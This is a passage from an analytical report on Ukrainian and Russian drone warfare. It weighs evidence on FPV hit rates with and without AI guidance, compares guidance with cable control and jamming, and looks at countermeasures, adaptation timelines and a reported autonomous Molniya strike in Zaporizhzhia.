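The 43 percent success rate covers only drones that took off. Jajcay's team turned down many requests because of weather, technical faults or jamming, and when he includes these, the rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent. The team must therefore have declined between 40 and 115 requests for every 100 sorties it flew. About a quarter of the drones had faults that kept them on the ground.

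In the vast majority of hits, the FPV struck a target that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit, so these hits mattered less than they might seem to. Jajcay estimates that fewer than 10% of missions achieved something only an FPV could do. The earlier strikes also raise the hit rate, because a damaged vehicle usually stays where it is and is easier to hit than a moving one.

Other estimates are mostly lower. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a London defence think tank's survey of the 2024 fighting, found that 20–40 percent of Ukrainian FPVs hit their targets. Front-line operators told Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy, that FPV missions usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled operators typically reach 30 to 50 percent. Jajcay's team did about as well as the highly skilled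 operators in Bondar's study, even though most of the pilots he met had learned on the job.

Observers have thus put the unaided hit rate in Ukraine anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, but they counted different crews and probably different sorties. Measuring how much machine guidance adds requires choosing one of these figures as the baseline.

### What guidance is supposed to add

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, one of the most widely used guidance modules. Its staff showed CSIS how an earlier version worked. The pilot flips a switch to lock on to a truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the truck's outline as it moves.

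Machine guidance could let the pilot lock on before the drone comes within range of the small jammers that protect vehicles, and let the drone finish its dive behind a hill or building that blocks the radio signal. It could also make up for the delay in what the pilot sees. Operators told Bondar that this delay is two to three seconds, which is enough to miss a moving vehicle. Guidance should therefore save some sorties that would have lost their link and some that the pilot would have crashed.

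Bondar's interviewees estimated that the combined effect was to raise hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. She reports that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers. As a result, she writes, a unit can often deal with a target using one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Her summary calls this a three- to fourfold improvement.

These figures don't quite fit together. A rise from 10–20 to 70–80 percent is a gain of between three and a half and eight times, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. Eight or nine drones per target implies a starting rate of 11 or 12 percent, which would make the gain about sixfold. The summary's figure of three to four times is right only if unaided crews were already hitting about 20 percent of the time. Rounded recollections often disagree like this, and the interviewees may still be right about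 the direction and even the rough size of the gain, but nobody in the study describes counting launches.

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, says AI raises FPV accuracy from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. His guided figure matches Bondar's upper one, but his unaided figure is the one her sources gave for highly skilled operators. Using that higher unaided figure reduces the gain to between 1.6 and 2.7 times. He also quotes Viktor Sakharchuk, the head of a Ukrainian robotics firm, as saying that poorly trained do-it-yourself guidance kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed. None of the headline figures seems to include those kits.

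Later figures come mostly from companies that sell the equipment. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports the two firms' claim that an FPV with the TFL-1 is two to four times more effective in strikes. *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (Aviation Week, 2026) quotes Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, as saying that munitions using its software have hit rates of 75 percent or higher in real conflicts. That is close to Bondar's figure, but it covers other weapons, and Tseng has an interest in reporting a high rate.

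One front-line unit ordered a first batch of TFL-1 modules despite some early scepticism, and all of its first ten launches hit, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Le Monde report. A drone that hit 43 percent of the time would almost never hit ten times in a row, so guidance almost certainly helped if conditions were normal. But a drone with a true hit rate of 74 percent would do so about once in every twenty attempts, so the result is consistent with any true hit rate from the mid-seventies up. A unit trying out a new device also tends to choose a clear day and a good target.

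Official Ukrainian data don't yet show how machine guidance affects hit rates. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports more than 800,000 verified drone strikes since the start of the year, with about 167,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded (*The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets*, 2026). Units earn points for each confirmed strike and spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to record hits but no similar reason to record misses. The ministry's total doesn't separate machine-guided drones from piloted ones, and a hit rate can't be calculated without the number of launches.

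Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, reported the largest increase. He said the effectiveness of Ukrainian combat drones had risen from 4 to 33 percent, according to UNITED24 Media. The figure is hard to interpret. Skilled crews were reaching 33 percent by hand in early 2025, so he probably wasn't counting hits per launch as Bondar's sources did. The figure also covers drones in general, in years when almost everything about them improved.

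### A worked example

Jajcay's log allows a rough check on these claims. Of every 100 sorties, his team lost 31 to enemy jamming, 3 to Ukrainian jamming and 3 to signals from other drones. In those 37 cases, a drone that no longer needed its radio link might have continued to the target.

Of the 63 sorties that kept their link, 43 hit, or 68 percent. If guidance saved all 37 that lost it, and those hit at the same rate, the overall hit rate would rise from 43 to 68 percent, or 1.6 times as many hits. If all 37 hit, the rate would be 80 percent, or 1.9 times as many hits. That is too generous, because a drone with a good link can still carry a dud warhead or run out of battery.

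So guidance would have given this team between 1.6 and 1.9 times as many hits per launch. The team used about 2.3 drones per hit and would have used between 1.25 and 1.5 with guidance. That would have saved roughly one drone per target, whereas the CSIS interviewees spoke of saving about seven.

The table puts the different claims side by side.

| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Gain | Where the figures come from |
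|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | 3.5–8 times (3–4 in the study's summary) | Interviews with officers and manufacturers |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | 1.6–2.7 times | An analyst's article |
| Jajcay, worked example | 43% | 68–80% | 1.6–1.9 times | One team's count, plus the arithmetic above |
| Smith | Not given | Not given | 2–4 times | The manufacturers |

Reported hit rates for machine-guided drones range from about 70 to 80 percent. Nearly all the disagreement is over the rates for unaided drones, so a headline of "four times" mainly reflects how poorly those drones performed.

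The calculation could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that the pilot had locked on to the target before the link failed. Terminal guidance doesn't help a drone that loses its signal before the target is in view, and Jajcay doesn't say how many of the 31 lost it that early. Some of the 31 could also have been avoided without software, because his commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on.

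On the other hand, guidance might have saved some of the ten or so sorties that failed for other reasons, since experienced pilots regularly miss and crash. It might also have let the team accept missions it declined because of jamming. If the team had flown every request and hit the target on 68 percent of them, its success rate per request would have been 2.3 to 3.4 times the actual 20–30 percent. The real gain would probably have been far smaller, because many requests came in bad weather or when the team had a broken drone, and a guidance module fixes neither.

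If most FPV missions really do succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and guidance raises that to even 60 percent for less able crews, their success rate would be at least four times as high. This is perhaps the best defence of the CSIS number. Jajcay says it can take months to train a highly proficient pilot, and an army short of people may care more about what guidance does for its average crew than for its best one. But the comparison then has to include the alternative of training the average crew better, which by Bondar's own figures would help a great deal.

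In July 2026 Trench Art, a website that covers the war, replied to Jajcay that his disillusionment was justified at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem he described. Guidance reached FPVs on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. That may well be right, and it makes his log a poor guide to how today's drones perform. The log is still useful as a baseline, because measuring the effect of guidance requires an estimate of how the same team would have done without it. But the baseline has probably changed too. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes how FPVs have spread over a much wider range of radio frequencies and begun to use digital video links, while jammers still don't cover the whole range. A radio-controlled drone in 2026 may lose its link less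 often than Jajcay's did, in which case guidance would save fewer sorties.

An optical cable would also have saved the 37 lost sorties, so Jajcay's count can't show whether autonomy was the better remedy.

### What else differs between guided and piloted sorties

All of these comparisons set one group of sorties beside another, and the groups differ in more than software.

Crew skill is the largest problem in comparing hit rates with and without guidance. Bondar's figures imply that a skilled pilot hits two to five times as often as most others, which is about the difference people attribute to guidance. Good units also tend to get new equipment early. Rozouvan (2026), in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, reports that these American drones, which use AI to identify targets, went to Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. That branch makes up 2.5 percent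 of Ukraine's military personnel and claims 35 percent of the targets hit, according to the headline of Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* (2026). The contrast is partly artificial, since most soldiers in other branches don't fly drones. Still, if that branch's guided drones do better than another brigade's piloted ones, much of the difference may come from the pilots' skill.

Hit rates also depend on the target and its surroundings. Guidance works best on large, high-value targets such as tanks and guns, but according to the CSIS study it does not reliably strike a chosen point on a vehicle. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius". Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted targeting often fails in cluttered terrain. The software has trouble with trees and sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle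 for a vehicle, so people have to double-check its target locks. Russian infantry in his sector move in groups of two or three through forest and tunnels, so a hit rate against trucks on a road twenty kilometres behind the front is a poor guide to the hit rate against them.

A soldier interviewed by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, was more positive than Volkov. He called the technology "super" because the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away when the pilot can't see it. Both men may be describing their own experience accurately, as the software probably detects targets better than a tired pilot in open country and worse in a wood.

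Weather and light also vary by season. Jajcay points out that it is dark for 14 hours a day in a Ukrainian winter and that few FPVs have night cameras. Comparing piloted flights in winter with guided flights in summer would therefore credit the software with gains that came from better weather and longer days.

Commanders also choose which missions get guided drones. Saving them for heavily jammed places makes guidance look less effective than it is, while saving them for valuable vehicles that a reconnaissance drone is already watching makes it look more effective. Installing a guidance module often means replacing an old analogue camera with a digital one, and the better picture may itself help the pilot find the target.

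Jajcay and CSIS define a hit differently. Jajcay excluded drones that struck the target but failed to explode, which happened in about one in ten sorties. CSIS counts a guided drone as successful if it arrives within a reasonable radius of the target. By the CSIS definition, Jajcay's team would have had 53 hits per 100 sorties instead of 43. Hits may also differ in how much damage they do. If guided drones hit 1.6 times as often, but each hit is a quarter less likely to disable the vehicle because it lands in the wrong place, they would disable only 1.2 times as many vehicles per sortie. The quarter is hypothetical, because nobody has published a figure for damage per hit.

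### What a fair comparison would need

The TFL-1's guidance can be switched on and off, which makes an experiment unusually easy. A brigade could give its crews identical drones with the module installed and draw lots before each launch to decide whether the pilot may use it. The crew, camera, sector and season would then be the same with and without guidance. The officer would have to choose the target before the draw, because otherwise crews would save the difficult targets for the drones with guidance switched on.

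The brigade would need to record every launch and every request it declined, with its reason for declining. Someone outside the crew and the manufacturer would have to judge the results from a second drone's video, including whether the vehicle could still move. A third group of sorties with cable-guided drones would show whether autonomy works better than the alternative that units already use.

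The trial could be small, since about 60 launches of each kind would normally be enough to tell a 43 percent hit rate from a 68 percent one. Telling 68 from 80 percent, which might be the gap between machine guidance and control by cable, would take about 200 of each. Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy. The points system for confirmed strikes already includes a check on whether a target was hit, so the ministry would mainly have to record each launch and whether guidance was on.

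Guided drones have been scarce for most of the war, so some crews have gone without them anyway. This weakens the objection a commander might make that assigning the drones by lot would deny some crews the better weapon. A brigade may have run such a trial and kept the results secret, but the public debate about adopting autonomy can't draw on them.

### How many drones have guidance

The number of guided drones has grown quickly since Ukraine began buying them in 2024. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukrainian manufacturers now build tens of thousands of drones a month with modules from The Fourth Law. In July 2026, The Fourth Law and TAF Industries, a large drone maker, certified a guided FPV with a range of about 40 kilometres, which units can order through the state procurement system.

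Molloy's figure of 4.5 million FPVs built in 2025 works out at 375,000 a month. If "tens of thousands" means anything from 20,000 to 90,000, The Fourth Law's modules are on roughly 5 to 25 percent of production at that rate. Counting other firms' modules would raise the share, but Ukrainian industry also had the capacity to double its output in 2026, which would halve it. The Fourth Law supplied its own number, and a module on a drone doesn't mean that the pilot used it. Guided FPVs have probably become common, but most FPVs probably still fly without guidance. CEPA's article featuring an interview with Volkov reported that simpler cable-guided drones continued to dominate the battlefield while units waited for AI systems to improve.

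Rozouvan's source, who is close to the manufacturer, confirmed that Ukraine had also received tens of thousands of Bumblebee drones from an American company by April 2026. The software picks out possible targets and the operator chooses among them. The source said the company had deliberately stopped short of full autonomy. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of the Khartiia Brigade had described the drone as able to work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. They may have meant only that it finishes the attack alone once someone has chosen the target.

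Machine guidance seems to be most common among mid-range drones. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that Ukraine has used more than 10,000 Hornets, another product of the same company. Its source said that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes describes the system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, which could mean either terminal guidance or something closer to target selection, depending on whether a person approves the target first. When Bondar wrote, a person still mostly steered the final approach of the larger Lyutyi, which CSIS credits with up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian refineries.

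### Autonomous target selection and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Both armies are also experimenting with drones that pick their own targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Russia put AI elements in its Lancet loitering munition long before it began adding AI to the cheap Molniya. He expects Russia to eventually add it to the long-range Shahed too. According to Fedorov, the former defence minister, Ukrainian forces are testing their own systems over Crimea and have reported no deaths from them.

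Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that a drone of this kind struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The New York Times based its account on what Ukrainian forensic investigators, drone specialists and military officials learned from the remains of this drone and other Molniyas that had struck Zaporizhzhia. Besides the missing antenna, they point out that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. Its computer held pictures of the terrain, which would have kept it on course, and the code that listed its types of target.

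Some of this has outside support. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin module, according to The Insider. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in the New York Times article, and the description of the code comes from one side in the war. The missing antenna and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering. They are weaker evidence that the drone chose a target, since it could have used its terrain pictures to fly to a fixed point. The claim that it chose a target depends on the code, and the investigators' reading of the code is detailed enough to be credible.

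Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. The operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, apparently to find the propane tanks, but it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men, but it would count as a failed sortie in a log like Jajcay's.

Nobody has published a hit rate for weapons of this type. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, launching them in waves, and that some failed to explode. An interceptor drone brought down another Molniya in early July, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). These cases show that the weapons exist and can kill people, but without the number of launches, we can't tell whether they hit more often than piloted drones.

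## Jamming, cables and other countermeasures

Jajcay's team lost 37 of every 100 sorties to jamming and interference. Machine guidance might have saved those sorties, but so might an optical cable, which needs no autonomy. Crews in Ukraine have had both since about 2024, and many near the front now rely on the cable. The dates when each side copied or countered the other's inventions also give a rough idea of how long a technical lead lasts.

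### How jamming works

A drone that a pilot flies by radio depends on a control link, which carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and a video link, which carries the camera's picture back. Long-range drones usually also rely on satellite navigation, in which an onboard receiver calculates the drone's position from the signals of satellites such as the American GPS fleet.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver uses, and if the noise is strong enough, the receiver can't pick out the real signal. An FPV drone attacking a vehicle that carries its own jammer flies away from its pilot and towards the jammer, so the control link tends to fail near the end of the flight. To break the video link, a jammer has to drown out the signal at the pilot's receiver. Satellite navigation signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, which makes them easier to jam than either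 link. An enemy can also imitate them, making the receiver calculate a false position.

Radio links have weaknesses even without jamming. A drone that drops behind a hill or a building loses its link. Transmitting also reveals the crew's position, and Molloy describes teams keeping their antennas well away from the operator, who is one of the enemy's top targets. Pettyjohn (2024) found in *Evolution Not Revolution*, a Center for a New American Security study, that both sides used drone-tracking software to find and attack operators.

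These problems created demand for autonomy. If software can finish an attack alone, losing the link in the last seconds matters much less, and software that compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain can replace satellite navigation. But the same problems also created demand for better radios and antennas, and for cables.

### Measure and countermeasure since 2022

Jamming defeated the Excalibur, an expensive American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS, early in the war. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that its hit rate fell from 70 percent when Ukraine first used it to 6 percent six weeks later, according to Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). Confidential Ukrainian assessments, which the Washington Post obtained and the Sun Journal reprinted, also put the hit rate below 10 percent, but they describe a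 decline over months. Six weeks may therefore be the fastest case rather than the typical one. Ukraine stopped using the shells in 2023. Leaked American documents suggested that jamming was also affecting the JDAM, a satellite-guided bomb, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*.

Nobody steers an Excalibur shell after firing it, so in that sense it was already independent of an operator. It failed because it still needed an outside signal, GPS.

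FPVs appeared in Ukraine around the middle of 2022, and both armies responded with jammers, from small units on vehicles to large ones that cover an area. According to Molloy, most FPVs in 2023 used two main bands. Drone makers then moved beyond those bands, and the jammers have not caught up. A defender who knew the frequency of early analogue video could also tune in and see where the drone was heading, but digital links that jump between frequencies have largely stopped this.

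Electronic warfare equipment became outdated quickly in Ukraine. According to the trade magazine European Security & Defence, a 2025 conference presentation held that almost none of the equipment from 2020 or earlier that allies had sent was usable. Iaroslav Kalinin, who runs the Ukrainian electronic warfare firm Infozahyst, told the magazine that he was most worried by Russian antennas that cancel out jamming of satellite signals. He credited them with about 70 percent of the capability of Russia's glide bombs and long-range Shahed drones, and said Ukraine had nothing as good.

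Ukrainian engineers showed the military a drone guided by optical cable in 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). The General Staff thought it impractical, largely because a 10-kilometre spool then cost around $3,000, nearly ten times as much as an ordinary FPV. The first documented Russian one flew in March 2024, and Russia began using them at scale that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region and had to bring in supplies along a single road. Jammers on the trucks were useless against them. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, writes that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, an unprecedented ratio. Ukraine withdrew from the region in March 2025.

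Russian engineers had considered autonomy. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) reports that both sides were looking to AI to overcome jamming at the time, but that autonomous targeting was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware on each drone. The Russians therefore chose control by cable, which anti-tank missiles had used since the Cold War. In September 2025 they extended it to the Molniya-2, a cheap fixed-wing drone that can fly farther than an FPV, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

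Russia's next answer to jamming also kept a pilot in control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Russian forces began attaching terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front. Hills do not block a satellite link, and ground jammers struggle to disrupt it. Ukraine asked SpaceX to intervene. According to DroneXL (2026), the company first cut off any terminal moving faster than roughly 75 to 90 km/h, which stopped fixed-wing drones but spared most of Ukraine's slower FPVs. Then, on 5 February 2026, it switched off every terminal in Ukraine and the occupied territory that was not on a list of approved users.

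The second step also disrupted ordinary communications for Russian headquarters and infantry, who had been using smuggled terminals. OSW (2026), the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, noted the disruption within days, and a Moscow politician called the result "a hellish mess", according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*.

Ukrainian mid-range drones still fly by satellite link, but some now have backup software. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, if jamming cuts the link on the approach, the drone can switch to an automatic mode and attack the target its operator had designated, which counts as terminal guidance in this report.

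### What a cable gives and what it costs

A cable-guided drone carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds behind it. It doesn't send or receive radio signals, so jammers can't stop it and direction-finders can't detect it. The pilot gets a clear picture all the way to the target, even when the drone is below the horizon or inside a building. Soldiers in dugouts and cellars used to be fairly safe from FPVs but no longer are. Crews also land these drones beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass.

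Range was at first the main limit on fibre-optic drones. In the spring of 2025 most Ukrainian spools held 10 kilometres of fibre. By January 2026 the typical range on both sides was 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of Russian efforts to reach 65. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that a Chinese firm now offers spools of 70, 80 and 100 kilometres on the Russian market. A spool that long makes the drone heavier, so it loses speed and agility and may have to carry a smaller warhead.

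The price of fibre has fallen sharply. One of Molloy's interviewees, whose company built a cable drone in 2022, said that 500 metres cost $1,000, or $2,000 a kilometre. The 10-kilometre spool at $3,000 works out at $300 a kilometre, and the Chinese firm charges 300 yuan, or about $45, a kilometre. Even at that price, the fibre for a 20-kilometre flight costs about $900, more than a complete radio-controlled FPV, which usually costs several hundred dollars. The fall may not last, because AI data centres are buying so much fibre that a Ukrainian defence firm reported a tenfold price rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*.

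Kalinin thought the cable's handling was a bigger problem than its price. He said in May 2025 that only about one operator in ten could fly these drones well. The pilot has to remember every bush the fibre has crossed, a sharp turn can snap it, and cold makes it brittle. The spool also leaves less capacity for explosive, so on longer flights the drone can't carry the grenade that works best against tanks. In woodland it has to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers in Kursk shot down many drones flying this way. Fibre glitters in the sun and can lead the enemy back to the launch site.

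Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that cable drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Kalinin, whose company sells electronic warfare equipment, had expected them to remain a specialist weapon, at about one for every ten ordinary FPVs. The National Guard includes some of the country's best drone units, so the share elsewhere may be lower. But the National Guard's share rose in the same period that guidance modules became common, which suggests that crews who could get both often preferred to keep a pilot in control.

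### Where machine guidance struggles

Guidance software needs a clear view of its target. In November 2025 a Russian column drove into Pokrovsk in fog so dense that Ukrainian drones, which would normally have destroyed it, could not find it. Autonomy has therefore not made drones an all-weather weapon, though human pilots cannot see through fog either, so fog is no reason to prefer cable-controlled drones.

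Once software has locked on to a moving target such as a truck, it can correct the drone's course without waiting for the picture to reach a pilot and for his commands to come back. But if the truck passes behind trees or smoke, the software has to find it again, whereas a pilot can guess where it will come out. This problem is worse when the link fails earlier, because the truck can travel a long way in the minutes that the drone flies without a link. Stored pictures of the terrain can guide the drone to a bridge or a fuel depot, but not to a truck that has moved.

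Decoys and camouflage matter more as software takes over more of the decision. With terminal guidance, a dummy tank has to deceive the person who chooses the target. If the drone selects its own targets, the dummy only has to resemble the pictures used to train the software, and disguises like the tyres and paint on Russian aircraft may be enough to hide a real vehicle. Even Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister who thinks drones are transforming war, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that fully autonomous weapons are immature and often perform below expectations.

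Jajcay's log allows a rough comparison of the two remedies. Alexey Chadaev, whose organisation makes Russia's best-known cable drone, claimed in 2024 that the fibre broke in one or two of every ten launches. If Jajcay's team had flown cable drones with that failure rate, 80 to 90 of every 100 sorties would have kept their link, instead of 63. At the team's usual 68 percent success rate with a working link, that would have meant 55 to 61 hits per 100 sorties instead of 43.

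Guidance would have produced 68 hits if it had saved all 37 sorties that lost their link, but it can save a sortie only if the pilot locked on before the link failed. It would have had to save between 17 and 27 of the 37 to match the cable. Nobody has published how often pilots lock on in time, so either could have produced more hits. The comparison also depends on a manufacturer's figure, and it ignores the cable drone's smaller warhead and better picture. Still, guidance probably gives skilled crews at short range little gain over the cable, and it may do worse.

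Autonomy has a greater advantage over cables at long range and when skilled pilots are scarce. A 100-kilometre cable is heavy for a small aircraft, so drones that strike far behind the front need either software that guides them or a satellite link, which its operator can switch off or an enemy can jam. If only a minority of operators can handle a cable, an army short of skilled pilots gains more from guidance that soldiers can learn to use in a day.

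### Defences that work whatever guides the drone

Neither remedy gets a drone through a net. According to *RUSI*, Unmanned Airspace's summary of a RUSI report, both armies have built tunnels of netting over supply roads, some of them kilometres long. It says Russian vehicles and positions are also protected by nets, padding and bar armour set away from the hull. RUSI's researchers consider Russia's defences against drones the most formidable in the world and say that learning to engage drones is central to Russian infantry's short training. The usual last resort is a shotgun, because a small object moving at 60 km/h is very hard to hit with a rifle.

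Physical defences shrink the gain from autonomy. If nets, armour and guns stopped 40 percent of the drones that would otherwise have hit, Jajcay's 43 hits per hundred sorties would fall to 26, and the 68 he might have had with guidance would fall to 41. Guidance would then add 15 hits instead of 25. Some physical defences also favour the human pilot. Videos show Russian cable drones flying underneath the nets to reach the trucks, which a pilot with a clear picture can do but software that simply steers at a locked image probably can't. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* describes a fence-like device that snags and cuts the drones' fibre-optic cable, which Ukraine had fielded by October 2026.

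Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, are the fastest-growing countermeasure. Molloy dates the first Ukrainian success against a fixed-wing drone to February 2024. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and its output has since grown eightfold. One Ukrainian brigade says that interceptors now bring down a third of the Russian air targets destroyed over the country. They cost a small fraction of the price of an air-defence missile. People still fly them, with help from a crew that reads the radar. An officer told Molloy that all the manufacturers were working on fully autonomous versions but "they are not there yet".

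Kalinin said that in 2024 Russia lost at least 1,000 reconnaissance drones to interceptors directed by a new Ukrainian network of small radars, and that parts of its front had no reconnaissance for a time. Russia responded in two ways. By May 2025 it was flying drones that locate such radars by their signals, and was getting better at it. It had also begun to mix its Shaheds with cheap decoys that look similar in the air, so that the defenders waste ammunition on them. Ukraine stopped publishing how many Shaheds it had shot down because nobody could reliably tell them from the decoys.

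### How long a lead has lasted

In Ukraine, engineers can change a drone or a jammer faster than an army can equip itself with the result. The dramatic figures usually given for the speed of adaptation there describe the engineers' work. Patt told Congress that a new weapon works at its peak for about two weeks, and Zagorodnyuk writes of months, weeks or even days. Kryzhanivska cites a radio interview in which an executive of the British-Ukrainian drone maker Trypillian said that what soldiers ask for changes about every two to three months. The table gives seven cases with dates good enough to estimate the gap between changing a device and equipping an army with it.

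| Advantage | Who had it first | When the other side matched or countered it | Gap | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS-guided shells | Ukraine | Russian jamming cut hits below 10 percent | 6 weeks to some months | Isegoria, Sun Journal |
| FPV attack drones | Ukraine, mid-2022 | Russia used them widely by summer 2023 | About 12 months | European Security & Defence, Pettyjohn |
| Cable drones, first examples in combat | Russia, March 2024 | Ukraine built its own within the month | About 1 week | Molloy |
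| Cable drones at scale | Russia, August 2024 | Ukraine, from mid-2025 | 11 months or more | Sutea |
| Radars that direct interceptors | Ukraine, during 2024 | Russia was locating the radars by May 2025 | 5 to 16 months | European Security & Defence |
| Mass Shahed attacks | Russia, late 2022 | Ukraine had many cheap interceptors by spring 2025 | About 30 months | Zagorodnyuk, European Security & Defence |
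| Starlink on strike drones | Russia, end of 2025 | SpaceX cut them off on 5 February 2026 | 1 to 2 months | Carnegie Endowment, DroneXL |

The two rows on cable drones explain much of the disagreement about speed. Ukraine could build a cable drone almost immediately because its engineers had done so two years earlier. But in March 2025 a senior Ukrainian drone commander estimated that only one unit in ten was using them effectively, and in July a captain at Pokrovsk told The Moscow Times (2025) that Kyiv still had no centralised production. A Ukrainian maker quoted in the same article expected to catch up within a few months, which would make the gap closer to 13 to 15 months than 11. Army Recognition's *Electronic Warfare How Fiber-Optic FPV Drones Are Redefining the Ukrainian Battlefield* dates Ukraine's adoption to early 2025, which is right for elite units such as the Azov Brigade.

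A side that only had to jam or switch something off responded in one or two months, while a side that had to build, buy and train generally took about a year. The response to the Shahed was slower. Ukraine shot Shaheds down with missiles and guns all along, but it took 30 months to develop a defence cheap enough to use every night. But by September 2026 Russia was sending faster jet-powered drones that the existing defences handled badly.

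These estimates are rough. Several of the dates are accurate only to a season, and analysts write about the innovations that worked, so the estimates leave out small advantages that the enemy cancelled within days. The other side has not closed some leads at all. Pettyjohn found that Russia quickly copied Ukraine's innovations because they used commercial parts that anyone could buy, but Ukraine could not fully match Russia's military reconnaissance drones. Kalinin's anti-jamming antennas may be another lead that remains open.

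None of the seven cases is about autonomy. The closest example began in May 2025, when Fedorov announced that Ukraine had used FPV drones that picked their own targets after a larger drone carried them up to 300 kilometres. By the following month, Russia was using the V2U, which also selects its own targets. Russian engineers had probably been developing it for some time, so the two armies seem to have arrived at the idea separately, with neither gaining a significant lead.

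### Whether encryption slows copying

CSIS's interviewees have some reason to hope that encryption would make software slower to copy than hardware. Encryption would hide which vehicles the software recognises, and so which disguises might work. It would also keep a captor from simply installing the program on his own drones, as he could with the readable code that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage.

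But a drone that attacks without a link has to decrypt its own software in flight, so the key is on board when it crashes. Special chips can make the key hard to extract, at some cost. And the enemy may not need the code. To copy the cable drone, Ukraine only had to see that it worked. Programs that recognise vehicles in video rest on published research and run on small computers that are on sale. Pettyjohn judged in early 2024 that Ukraine consistently led in software and commercial technology, but that Russia adapted quickly. Russian drones now have terminal guidance too, although nobody has published dates that would show how far behind they were.

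Encryption also doesn't protect a drone from nets or interceptors, which work whether or not the defender knows how the drone finds its targets. The more durable lead probably comes from the millions of hours of combat video an army uses to train its software and the speed with which it sends out new versions. An enemy can't recover either from a wreck, but Russia has been filming the same war for just as long.

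## Did drones move the front in Ukraine?

A better hit rate helps an army win ground only if the extra hits keep the enemy from supplying, reinforcing or moving its troops. Drones have done this on a large scale twice in Ukraine. In 2025 Russia attacked the roads behind the Ukrainian lines and advanced. In 2026 Ukraine attacked Russian supplies at longer range, partly with self-guiding drones, and the Russian advance stopped. Autonomy played almost no part in Russia's campaign, and the Russian advance was slowing before Ukraine's best-known self-guiding drone appeared at the front.

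### Casualties and destroyed vehicles

*How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, which Michael Horowitz, Erin Dumbacher and Lauren Kahn wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, attributes 75–85 percent of casualties in the frontline zone to drones, close to Kasapoğlu's 70–80 percent. Estimates of drones' share of vehicle losses vary much more. RUSI's survey of the 2024 fighting credited short-range drones with 60–70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, while another estimate credits FPVs with 10–15 percent of destroyed vehicles.

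A hypothetical month for one Russian battalion shows how such figures can all be right. The battalion loses 100 soldiers and 20 vehicles. Drones of all kinds hit 80 of the soldiers, most of them on foot and so vulnerable to a small charge. FPVs destroy 3 of the vehicles, larger drones that drop bombs and mines destroy 5, and artillery, missiles and ordinary mines destroy the other 12. Drones therefore cause 80 percent of the casualties and 40 percent of the vehicle losses, but FPVs alone cause only 15 percent of the vehicle losses. Including damaged vehicles raises the drones' share, because an FPV often cripples a vehicle without destroying it.

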